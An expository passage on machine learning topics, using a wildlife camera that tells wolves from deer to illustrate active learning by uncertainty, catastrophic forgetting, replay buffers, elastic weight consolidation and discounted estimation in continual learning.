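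Active learning uses the model's uncertainty to choose which examples people should label. Suppose the camera takes 10,000 photographs a month, ten of which show wolves, and the rangers have time to label 100. If they chose at random, they would label a wolf in only about one month in ten. Labelling the 100 photographs with the highest epistemic uncertainty might instead give them six of the ten wolves in the first month. Choosing by total uncertainty would work less well, because it would also select blurred photographs that no ranger can identify.

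A model that confidently labels wolves as deer will never select those photographs for labelling, so some of the 100 should be chosen at random. The rangers also need random photographs to measure calibration and estimate the missing mass, because unusual animals are overrepresented among photographs chosen for being unusual. The 100 photographs the model is most uncertain about may all show the same wolf on the same night, in which case labels after the first would add little.

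Labels must also come from people. If the camera's own predictions go back into the training set, every wolf it misclassified as a deer becomes a training example of a deer.

### Continual learning and forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the best-known difficulty in continual learning, where a model keeps training as new data arrive. If an engineer adds a "wolf" output and trains the network only on 200 new photographs of wolves, it can reach a low loss by answering "wolf" to everything, because that loss doesn't penalise mistakes about animals it learned earlier, such as deer.

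One remedy, a replay buffer, mixes stored photographs of deer, foxes and badgers into each new batch. Another protects the weights that mattered for the old animals. Elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, minimises

L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the old value of weight i and Fᵢ measures how sharply the old predictions depend on it. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if Fᵢ is 100, but only 0.00005 if Fᵢ is 0.01. This is a diagonal Laplace approximation with a new purpose, because the posterior from the old data serves as the prior for the new.

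Such methods preserve old knowledge, but a model of a changing world also has to become less certain when the world changes. Suppose someone has tossed a coin 1,000 times, with 500 heads, and a stranger then swaps it for a coin with two heads. After 100 more tosses, all heads, the Bayesian prediction for the probability of heads, starting from a flat prior, is still only 0.55. If each toss instead reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the prediction reaches about 0.81. If nobody swaps the coin, however, the typical error of this discounted estimate stays near 0.035 however many tosses are made, while weighting all tosses equally reduces it to 0.016 after 1,000.

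The best rate of forgetting depends on how often the world changes, which is uncertain. The best rate may also differ between parts of the problem, since wolves can arrive in a valley while the deer there look the same as before. Retraining changes the network's scores, so the engineer has to reset every threshold for abstaining and collect a new set of photographs for conformal prediction.

Manchingal and colleagues consider combining uncertainty modelling with continual learning an unsolved problem. They list replay, priors and task-specific parameters as ways to prevent forgetting, and online learning as a source of guarantees about a learner's regret. None of these methods specifies how much of its old certainty a model should keep after each update.
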